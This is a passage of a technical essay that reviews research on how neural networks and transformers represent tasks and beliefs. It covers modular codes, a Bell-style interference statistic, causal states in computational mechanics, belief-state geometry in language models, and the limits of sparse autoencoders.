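Johnston and Fusi's earlier networks performed every task on each input at once. People and animals more often do one task at a time and switch when the situation changes. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) give the example of buying fruit, where the right ripeness depends on whether you want to eat it now or later in the week.

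Let r be 1 for a ripe banana and −1 for an unripe one. A network with one output for "buy it for now" and another for "buy it for later" needs only r, because the answers are r and −r. A network with a single output also needs a cue c, which is 1 for "now" and −1 for "later". The answer is then r × c, which is xor in another notation, so no weighted sum of r and c can produce it. The representation needs more features, such as n, which equals r when the cue is "now" and 0 otherwise, and l, which equals r when the cue is "later" and 0 otherwise. The answer is then n − l.

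Johnston and Fusi call a code like this modular. In explicit modularity, each context has its own group of units, which are silent in the other context. In implicit modularity, the two contexts use perpendicular subspaces, but individual units can contribute to both. The alternative is an unstructured code, which mixes the variables and the cue in many combinations. With D yes-or-no variables and two contexts, a modular code needs 2D + 1 dimensions, and an unstructured one can need up to 2^(D+1) − 1. For ten variables, a modular code needs 21 dimensions and an unstructured one up to 2,047. The extra dimensions make the code more flexible, because a linear readout can learn any classification from a fully unstructured code.

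When every variable had its own direction in the input, the network's units split into one group per context, even though nobody had built that division into the wiring. When the input already mixed the variables nonlinearly, the network became either implicitly modular or unstructured, depending on how many tasks it learned. Johnston and Fusi report in *When and why modular representations emerge* (2026) that modular networks learn related tasks faster, while non-modular networks learn unrelated tasks faster.

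Whether a network keeps tasks apart can depend as much on the data as on the tasks. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) presents a theory of when neural activity becomes modular. As the title indicates, modularity depends on the range of values that the variables take together, not on whether they are statistically independent. Two networks could therefore learn the same tasks but differ in modularity because they were trained on different combinations of values.

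In the fruit example, n and l both contain ripeness, so the network keeps two copies of one variable. A readout that could multiply would need only r and c. The modules therefore don't show that the tasks lack common variables.

Doing one task at a time also reduces how much the network has to preserve. Suppose a stimulus has ten yes-or-no features, and each of ten tasks is to report a different one. A network that does all ten tasks at once must keep all 1,024 stimuli apart. If a cue selects one task, the microstate is the stimulus together with the cue. That makes 10,240 microstates, but the network gives only one yes-or-no answer, so two cells are enough. If the cue arrives after the stimulus has gone, the network must store every feature, so it needs the common refinement of all ten tasks again. Wentworth's regulator is similar, because it must store data before its game is chosen.

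### The Bell Boundary

Tasks can also interfere with each other because the network is too small. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an inequality from physics to try to find how large a shared representation needs to be. Bell's theorem limits how strongly measurements can be correlated if hidden properties fix every outcome in advance and the choice of one measurement doesn't affect the outcome of another. In their version, the shared representation takes the place of the hidden properties.

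Take two tasks from a family A and two from a family B. For each input, let A₁ be +1 if the network gets the first A task right and −1 if it gets it wrong, and define A₂, B₁ and B₂ in the same way. Let E₁₂ be the average of A₁ × B₂ over all inputs, and so on for the other pairs. The statistic is

S = E₁₁ + E₁₂ + E₂₁ − E₂₂.

For a single input, the same combination equals A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂). Since B₁ and B₂ are each +1 or −1, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The combination is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average S must lie between −2 and 2.

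In Wu and colleagues' simplest experiment, the input is four bits. The A tasks are X₁ and X₁ xor X₂, and the B tasks are X₃ and X₃ xor X₄. They trained separate networks for each pair of an A task and a B task, with 1 to 20 hidden units and 100 random starting points per size. The table gives the average correlations.

| Hidden units | X₁ with X₃ | X₁ with X₃ xor X₄ | X₁ xor X₂ with X₃ | Both xors | S |
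|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 2.31 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.01 |
| 6 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that no single shared representation could produce all four correlations in a network with three hidden units. They use the term "Bell Boundary" for the return to 2 in larger networks.

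A single representation could serve all four tasks even when S exceeds 2, because every correct answer is a function of the four input bits and the representation could simply keep those bits. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a single network can never exceed 2. Their S does so only because they combine results from four networks. With three hidden units, the networks got X₁ xor X₂ right 96% of the time when they learned it with X₃, but 88% of the time when they learned it with X₃ xor X₄. A₂ therefore has different errors in the two cases, and the algebra behind the limit no longer applies. If the other three pairs are perfect, S is 3 − E₂₂, which is above 2 if there are any errors on the hardest pair.

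So S detects a form of interference, in which how well the network learns one task depends on which other task it is paired with. Limited network size is one cause, and training is another. Four hidden units are enough to compute both xors. One unit can output X₁ − X₂ when that is positive and another X₂ − X₁ when that is positive, so their sum is X₁ xor X₂, and two more units can do the same for X₃ and X₄. Yet only 53% of runs at this size reached near-zero error. The small excess here comes from runs where training failed to find a solution that the network was large enough to represent.

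A value of 2 also doesn't show that the tasks share variables. The A tasks use only X₁ and X₂, and the B tasks use only X₃ and X₄, so a network made of two unconnected halves could solve every task and score 2.

The excess was larger in networks that classified images of two handwritten digits, where S reached 2.96. At that size, a network identified the right-hand digit in 99% of training images when its other task was to say whether the left-hand digit was a 0, but in only 65% when it had to identify the left-hand digit too. Among language models, S peaked at 2.22 for BERT on four dissimilar tasks and at 2.05 for Qwen3-8B, and it never exceeded 2 when BERT learned to recognise paraphrases in four languages. In the language tests, each task had its own examples, which Wu and colleagues paired at random. The correlations therefore depend only on how accurate the network is at each task, and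 don't show whether two tasks use the same features of an input.

### Which tasks help each other

In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020), Standley, Zamir and colleagues trained networks on combinations of visual tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. Some combinations improved accuracy and others reduced it, so they proposed dividing the tasks among a few networks, grouping tasks that help each other in the same network.

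Later research often looks for the cause in the gradients, the changes to the weights that would most quickly improve each task. Two tasks conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, with a negative cosine. Whether they conflict depends on training as well as on the tasks. In Xu's experiments, the cosine between different tasks' gradients was 0.24 to 0.38 under the strongest weight decay, but −0.17 to 0.18 when the weight decay was half as strong. In Wu and colleagues' four-bit experiment, the average cosine was about −0.81 with three hidden units, and larger networks solved every task even though the average cosine remained negative.

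How the tasks overlap affects whether a network can reuse what it has learned. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) built nine tasks, each combining one of three features to report, such as colour or shape, with one of three fingers to respond with. They trained networks on three or six of these tasks and tested them on three others that recombined familiar features and fingers. After training on three tasks, all the networks got about a quarter of the answers right. After six, ordinary networks got 49% right, and networks with attention layers got between 66% and 95%. Networks trained on six tasks also forgot less when they later learned the new ones.

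The choice of tasks matters as well as their number. Zhang and colleagues compared different sets of eight tasks using four features and four fingers. They linked a feature to a finger whenever some task combined them. If colour and shape occur only with two of the fingers, and the other features only with the other two, the set splits into two unconnected halves. Both generalisation and memory depended strongly on how well connected the set was, especially in networks with attention layers. This is plausibly because an unconnected set does not require the network to use a common code for both halves.

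Adding targets that all tasks share is another way to give them something in common. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that learn which actions lead to reward and also learn to predict their own next internal representation, the next reward and whether the episode will end. The method, MR.Q, matched or beat Newt, which plans with a learned model of the world, in all ten groups of tasks. They argue that learned representations contribute more than planning and suggest that the predictive targets may reduce interference.

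However, a version of MR.Q without the learned representation also matched or beat Newt in all four groups where it was tested, so MR.Q's lead over Newt is weak evidence about representations. MR.Q outperformed that simpler version in three of the four groups, which is better evidence. But this shows only that the predictive targets improve performance, since an agent could do well with either one set of variables for all its tasks or a separate set for each.

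### Fractured representations

A network can lack a shared variable even where a person would see an obvious one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that draw pictures by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

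The networks produced almost identical pictures, but their internal activity differed. In the evolved network for a skull, changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes to the trained network caused distortions that didn't correspond to the parts of the picture. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it splits one regularity into unconnected pieces. For example, a network could draw a symmetrical face by using distance from the midline as a shared variable for both sides, whereas a fractured network works out each side separately.

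They suspect that large networks have the same problem, but each network in this comparison learned a single picture. The evolved networks also produced many earlier pictures, and that history may matter as much as the difference between evolution and gradient descent.

### Measuring what tasks share

The simplest test is to look for groups of units that are active in only some tasks, but the result can depend on the type of unit. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes networks that reuse patterns of activity across tasks. For example, all tasks that require remembering a direction use the same ring of stable states. When the units could have only positive activity, each pattern had its own cluster of units, and disabling a cluster impaired only some tasks. A search for clusters finds nothing when a network has separate subspaces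 that mix all its units, as in implicit modularity.

Measuring the angles between subspaces solves that problem. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* reports on 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice. Four tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which requires remembering options presented in sequence, used a subspace nearly perpendicular to those. But perpendicular subspaces can contain copies of the same variable, as n and l both contain ripeness. Tasks can also share a subspace but use different variables from it. For example, activity may vary with size and brightness during two tasks, even if one task's readout uses only size and the other's only brightness.

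The angles also depend on when and where one measures them. In the choice networks, the researchers measured the subspaces while the cue indicated the task, and the angles may differ later, when the network compares the options. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* describes an image network in which the representations of two tasks were perpendicular in the middle layers and parallel in the deep ones. That pattern appeared under "rich" learning, in which training reshapes the internal features. Under "lazy" learning, which leaves those features mostly unchanged, no layer distinguished the tasks.

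Teaching a network something new through one task doesn't settle whether its tasks share a map either. The other tasks may fail to benefit even if they do share one, as with the Atlantic cities.

Removing part of a network's activity tests whether the network uses it. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes tests on recurrent networks in which the researchers set one subspace at a time to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on two tasks. Their index is positive only if removing one subspace mainly damages one task and removing another mainly damages the other. Requiring both results helps avoid the common mistake of concluding from a single removal that a task has its own subspace, when the task is simply more fragile and almost any damage would affect it more.

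The index can still miss a real division. The 11 tasks in one set of networks include comparing two stimuli and making the same comparison while ignoring distracting input. If a network uses the same comparison for both, removing it damages both tasks, while removing the part that filters out distractions damages only the harder one. No removal damages the simpler task alone, so the index isn't positive, even though the filter has its own subspace. Backup copies cause the opposite error. If a network stores a shared variable twice and either copy is enough, removing one copy harms neither task, so the variable appears unused.

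## Language models: predicting every continuation of a text

A language model receives a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The text is the microstate, and each possible continuation is an effect variable, because it either follows the text or doesn't. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 continuations of ten tokens. A model trained only to predict the next token still assigns a probability to each of them, because the probability of a continuation is a product of next-token probabilities. If "sat" follows "the cat" with probability 0.2, and "down" follows "the cat sat" with probability 0.5, then "sat down" follows "the cat" with probability 0.1.

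Two texts belong in the same cell only if each continuation is as likely after one as after the other. In ordinary language, this rule merges almost no texts, because a continuation that quotes one text word for word is at least slightly more likely after that text than after a different one. So if the effects of a text are compact, they must be compact in some way other than having few cells. Artificial processes are a good place to look for this compactness, since researchers can work out their cells exactly.

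### Causal states

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how much of a process's past an observer needs to predict its future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group two pasts together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call the groups causal states. One can build this partition by grouping the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting those groups wherever the probabilities differ for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The limit is the common refinement over all continuations. They prove that any partition that predicts equally well must refine this one, apart from pasts with zero probability.

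Despite their name, causal states are defined by prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield acknowledge that they are causal only in "an extremely weak sense", so a barometer's past readings would count as a cause of the weather. For a trained language model, the distinction between prediction and causation disappears, because an experimenter can feed it any text.

The Even Process, a simple example, produces 0s and 1s, with the 1s always in blocks of even length between 0s. After a 0 or a complete pair of 1s, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After an odd number of 1s, it must be 1. Pasts ending in 0, 011 or 01111 therefore share one causal state, the even state, and pasts ending in 01 or 0111 share the other, the odd state. Infinitely many pasts reduce to these two states, so one yes-or-no variable determines the probability of every continuation. The process spends two thirds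 of its time in the even state, so the entropy of the partition is about 0.92 bits.

A process can have only two causal states and still need more than a short memory of recent symbols to identify the current one. If the last ten symbols are all 1s, the full run of 1s could have an odd or even length. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) contrasts this with the Golden Mean Process, which also has two causal states but never produces two 0s in a row. In that process, the last symbol alone identifies the state.

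An observer who joins the Even Process midway adds two more cells. Before seeing anything, the observer gives the even state a probability of 2/3. After one 1 the probability is 1/2, after two it is 2/3 again, and it keeps alternating until the observer sees a 0 and knows the state.

### Two hidden states, infinitely many cells

A small change to the process makes the number of cells infinite. The Simple Nonunifilar Source has two hidden states, A and B. From A, it outputs a 1 and then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it outputs a 1 and stays in B, or outputs a 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

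A 0 tells the observer that the process is now in A. If n 1s have followed since then, the probability of being in B is n/(n + 1), so the chance that the next symbol is 0 is

n / (2(n + 1)).

This gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on. No value repeats, so every n needs its own causal state. Most of the differences are tiny, since from n = 9 onwards the chances all lie between 0.45 and 0.5. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the entropy of the infinite set of causal states as about 2.71 bits.

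In the Even Process, the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state, but here a 1 produced in A does not determine whether the process has left A. *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (2020) notes that, with few exceptions, processes with this ambiguity lead to uncountably many states of knowledge. Mess3 is an example with three hidden states and three symbols. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) describes its causal states as forming a fractal of nested triangles.

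All these processes are still compact in linear dimension. A belief state is the list of probabilities b₁, …, b_m that an ideal observer gives to the m hidden states after reading a text. The probability of any continuation is then

b₁ P(continuation | state 1) + … + b_m P(continuation | state m).

Because the beliefs add up to one, m − 1 numbers are enough for every continuation of any length.

| Process | Hidden states | Causal states | Entropy in bits | Linear dimension |
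|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even Process | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Simple Nonunifilar Source | 2 | Countably infinite | 2.71 | 1 |
| Mess3 | 3 | Uncountably infinite | Infinite | 2 |

### Belief states inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol represents these beliefs. They trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, the internal activity at each position in the text, which every layer adds to. They looked for weighted sums of the 64 activity values that matched the ideal observer's beliefs. A two-dimensional subspace reproduced the fractal closely, and the pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted these sums on 20% of the inputs and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which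 belief went with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre.

In Mess3, each belief state has its own next-symbol probabilities, so this experiment can't show whether the network keeps distinctions that matter only later. Another experiment used a process that outputs two random bits, then their xor, and repeats. This process has 36 belief states in four dimensions, and many of them give the same prediction for the next symbol, but the network still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states with an r² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

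But the full pattern was missing from the final layer and appeared only when they combined the activity of all the layers. The final layer only has to predict the next symbol, while later positions in the text can still draw on the earlier layers. Measuring only the final layer would have revealed a coarser partition than the one the network uses.

### One joint belief or several separate ones

Ordinary text depends on many variables, such as its topic, its author and the grammar of the current sentence. As with the memory in Wentworth's theorem, a joint belief about all of them can take far more numbers to describe than a separate belief about each, but separate beliefs are enough if the variables stay independent given the text.

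In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks represent independent processes jointly or separately. They ran five such processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and turned each combination of outputs into one of 432 tokens. Nothing in a token indicated that it had five parts. Each process has three latent dimensions, so a joint representation would vary in 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate ones would vary in only 5 × 2 = 10.

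After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the network's activity, while a joint representation would have needed 135. The five parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Networks with a 480-dimensional residual stream, which had room for a joint representation, also represented the five parts separately.

Each token's target probability is a product of five probabilities, one per process, and these products vary in 242 dimensions. Ten dimensions are enough for the network because its output step exponentiates weighted sums, so adding contributions from separate parts multiplies their probabilities. If its readouts were limited to weighted sums, it would need all 242.

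Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the separate beliefs inexact. If a token is very unlikely for one process, it is probably noise, so an ideal observer would also discount what it implies about the other four. The networks still compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to ten with 20% random tokens, but later used more dimensions when there was more noise. A network can therefore use fewer dimensions than exact prediction requires, with slightly worse predictions as a result. So we can safely infer a compact set of effects from a compact network only when the network makes no errors.

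#### Agents that respond to each other

Parts of the world also influence one another. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on simulated agents playing a game of telephone, in which each agent receives the previous agent's output. Tracking N agents jointly takes 9^N − 1 dimensions, or 59,048 for five agents, while tracking them separately takes 8N, or 40. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions containing 95% of the variance differed by at most one from the number predicted for separate beliefs.

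In a smaller system of two agents, Ehrlich and colleagues also replaced the network's belief about one agent with a belief taken from another sequence. The network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to what an ideal observer with the new belief would predict. This result is stronger evidence than a probe can give because it shows that the network uses the separate beliefs. Not every process they tried allowed such clean interventions.

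They also prove that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents in feedback, so we learn nothing about a process from the fact that it has such a description. The description saves dimensions only if the agents are simple enough. A process may also have several factored descriptions, and which one a transformer tends to learn is an open question.

Hiding part of the data made the representation larger. In another two-agent system, an observer who sees both agents' actions can keep separate beliefs in eight dimensions. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's actions from the sequence, an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions. The number of dimensions containing 95% of the networks' variance also rose, from 16 to 27 on average.

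This is consistent with the rule that removing effects can never refine a partition, because the hidden actions disappear from the text as well as from the targets, so the microstates change too. The observer must now allow for every action the hidden agent might have taken, and each possible action links the observer's beliefs about the two agents. Written language leaves out most of what writers see and do, so variables that are separate in the world may become linked in a good reader's beliefs.

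### Looking for beliefs in pretrained models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden processes. They had not trained the models on these processes, so each model had to learn the process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with a peak r² between 0.83 and 0.99.

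Short-range patterns in the letters are a simpler explanation for part of that score. For three of the four families of process, a probe could recover a good part of the beliefs even from activity produced by letters with only short-range patterns. The output of Qwen3.5-9B was typically only as accurate as that of a predictor that remembers the last three to five letters. For two families, however, the activity contained clearly more information about the beliefs than the next-letter probabilities did.

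When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief at the last ten positions, the predictions shifted to match it. They did not determine whether the information beyond the next-letter probabilities influences later predictions, as it would have to if the model represented every continuation. Because they chose processes with small, distinctive sets of beliefs, their results can't show how many variables a model tracks in ordinary text.

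Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary writing and added a variable to it. He had a language model write the text while he pushed its activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were assigned places on a ring, and the active one usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally moved to a neighbour. He then trained a smaller model with 110 million parameters on about 102 million tokens of this text.

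A probe on the small model's activity identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. It predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an r² of 0.49. The r² was 0.41 for a control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven. Most of the small model's score therefore comes from detecting the current direction in recent words, and only a small part from having learned which direction tends to come next.

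Even so, the small model learned to track an arbitrary variable that only slightly affected the text. If ordinary language contains many variables with similarly weak effects, a model can keep improving by representing more of them.

Counting such variables by linear dimension can also overcount them, because a single variable that runs around a circle takes up two linear dimensions, and one that follows a helix takes up three. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) had a Llama-3.2 model infer the parameters of a normal distribution from samples in the prompt, and found that its beliefs lay on curved surfaces. They also found that pushing the model's activity in a straight line moved it off the surface and had unintended effects.

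### Do large models agree?

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that large models are converging on a shared representation. Their evidence came largely from comparing nearest neighbours between two models. For each input, they listed the inputs closest to it in each model and counted how many were on both lists. With 1,000 inputs and lists of ten, unrelated models would share about 1% of each list by chance.

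Agreement on neighbours is a weak requirement. Suppose one model places four texts along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Every text has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the two pairs are farther apart in the first. Measures such as CKA, which Park used to compare the city networks, depend on all the distances.

When researchers compare two models, they often score every layer of one against every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 give 2,304, so larger models can get a higher best score by luck alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by shuffling which inputs correspond and measuring the scores that remain. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this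 correction, CKA and other global measures largely stopped rising with model size, while agreement on which inputs are neighbours kept rising. The distances between those neighbours did not converge in the same way.

The correction may have caused the loss of the global trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can remove the trend, and they conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

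*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlations for genuine representation. The shuffling test partly answers this, because a purely accidental match should survive shuffling, and the rise in neighbour agreement doesn't survive it. But, as with the city networks, even full agreement wouldn't show that the models share only a few variables.

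### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a way for a network to store more features than its activity has dimensions. Suppose a network represents 100 features, exactly one of which is active at a time. It can give each feature a direction on a circle, 3.6 degrees from the next. A weighted sum along a feature's direction is 1 when that feature is active and at most about 0.998 when any other is, so a cutoff at 0.999 detects it. PCA would correctly find that the activity has only two dimensions, even though it represents 100 features.

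The drawback of superposition is that small errors cause mistakes, and two features active together can look like a third. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for far more directions than dimensions, all nearly perpendicular to one another. In such networks, superposition works as long as only a small share of the features is active at once.

Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding these features. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and represents each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes the use of many directions at once. The dictionary's entries are called latents, and the researcher sets their number before training.

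#### What a bigger dictionary adds

The penalty can make the number of features depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a network receives one object at a time, in one of ten colours and ten shapes, and its activity is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. All the directions are perpendicular and have length one. A dictionary of 20 latents represents each object with two of them, such as "red" and "square", each with a coefficient of 1. A dictionary of 100 can have one latent for each combination, with a coefficient of about 1.41, which gives a smaller penalty. As the dictionary grows, "red" splits into "red square", "red circle" and eight others, although the network hasn't changed.

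| Measurement of the same network | Result |
|---|---|
| Cells | 100 |
| Linear dimension | 18 |
| Latents in the smaller dictionary | 20 |
| Latents in the larger dictionary | 100 |
| Variables, if each may take ten values | 2 |

Researchers call this feature splitting. With a continuous variable, it has no natural stopping point. If activity varies smoothly around a circle, eight latents can each cover an eighth of the circle, and a thousand can each cover a thousandth. The El Niño cells similarly became finer whenever the researchers asked for more of them.

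In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries converge on one complete list of basic features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary and found that its latents often decompose into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. We would expect this if dictionaries grow partly by recombining features, as with "red square".

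Leask and colleagues also tried "stitching", which combines latents from dictionaries of different sizes, and concluded that the dictionaries are incomplete. A larger dictionary can therefore contain information that a smaller one misses, as well as new combinations of what the smaller one already has. No particular size gives a finished list, so they suggest that researchers either look for other methods or choose a size to suit their task.

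The number of latents an autoencoder learns is poor evidence of how many variables a model has, whether that number keeps rising with dictionary size or levels off. It could level off even if the model has many variables, because a feature that appears once in ten million tokens does little to reduce the autoencoder's error and may never get a latent. A more informative test is whether the latents added by a larger dictionary improve predictions in a way that no combination of the old ones can.

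#### Separating the model from the tool

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a related test to Gemma-2-9B, using a published dictionary of 16,384 latents. He searched for groups of latents that together might represent a belief about one hidden variable as a triangle or pyramid, where each corner stands for certainty about one value. He notes that such a shape can be a "tiling artifact", in which each latent covers a different region of the same activity. If the group represents a real mixture of possibilities, its combined coordinates should predict the next token better than its best single latent does.

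Five of 13 candidate groups passed for at least some inputs, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also responded well when Levinson pushed the model's activity towards a corner, and random groups often scored nearly as high on that test. He calls the evidence preliminary. In a small network with five known processes, the same method recovered all five without supervision, but the average r² was only 0.61, so it probably misses or blurs some real structure in larger models too.

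If beliefs form such shapes, a dictionary of separate features is an awkward way to describe them. Shai and colleagues point out that two contexts produce similar activity when they imply similar futures, so extra dimensions would not make every direction perpendicular. An autoencoder describing a filled triangle with a few active latents may cut it into many small pieces, even though two coordinates would be enough.

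PCA has the opposite bias. In the experiment with five processes, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance, but the remaining 5% could be spread over a hundred other directions, each with a weak feature. Even within the 11, PCA can't detect superposition. Ehrlich and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own dimension counts, which they treat as a limit on the part of the belief that a linear probe can read. They rely on their interventions to show that the network uses that part, but that doesn't establish how much else the network stores.
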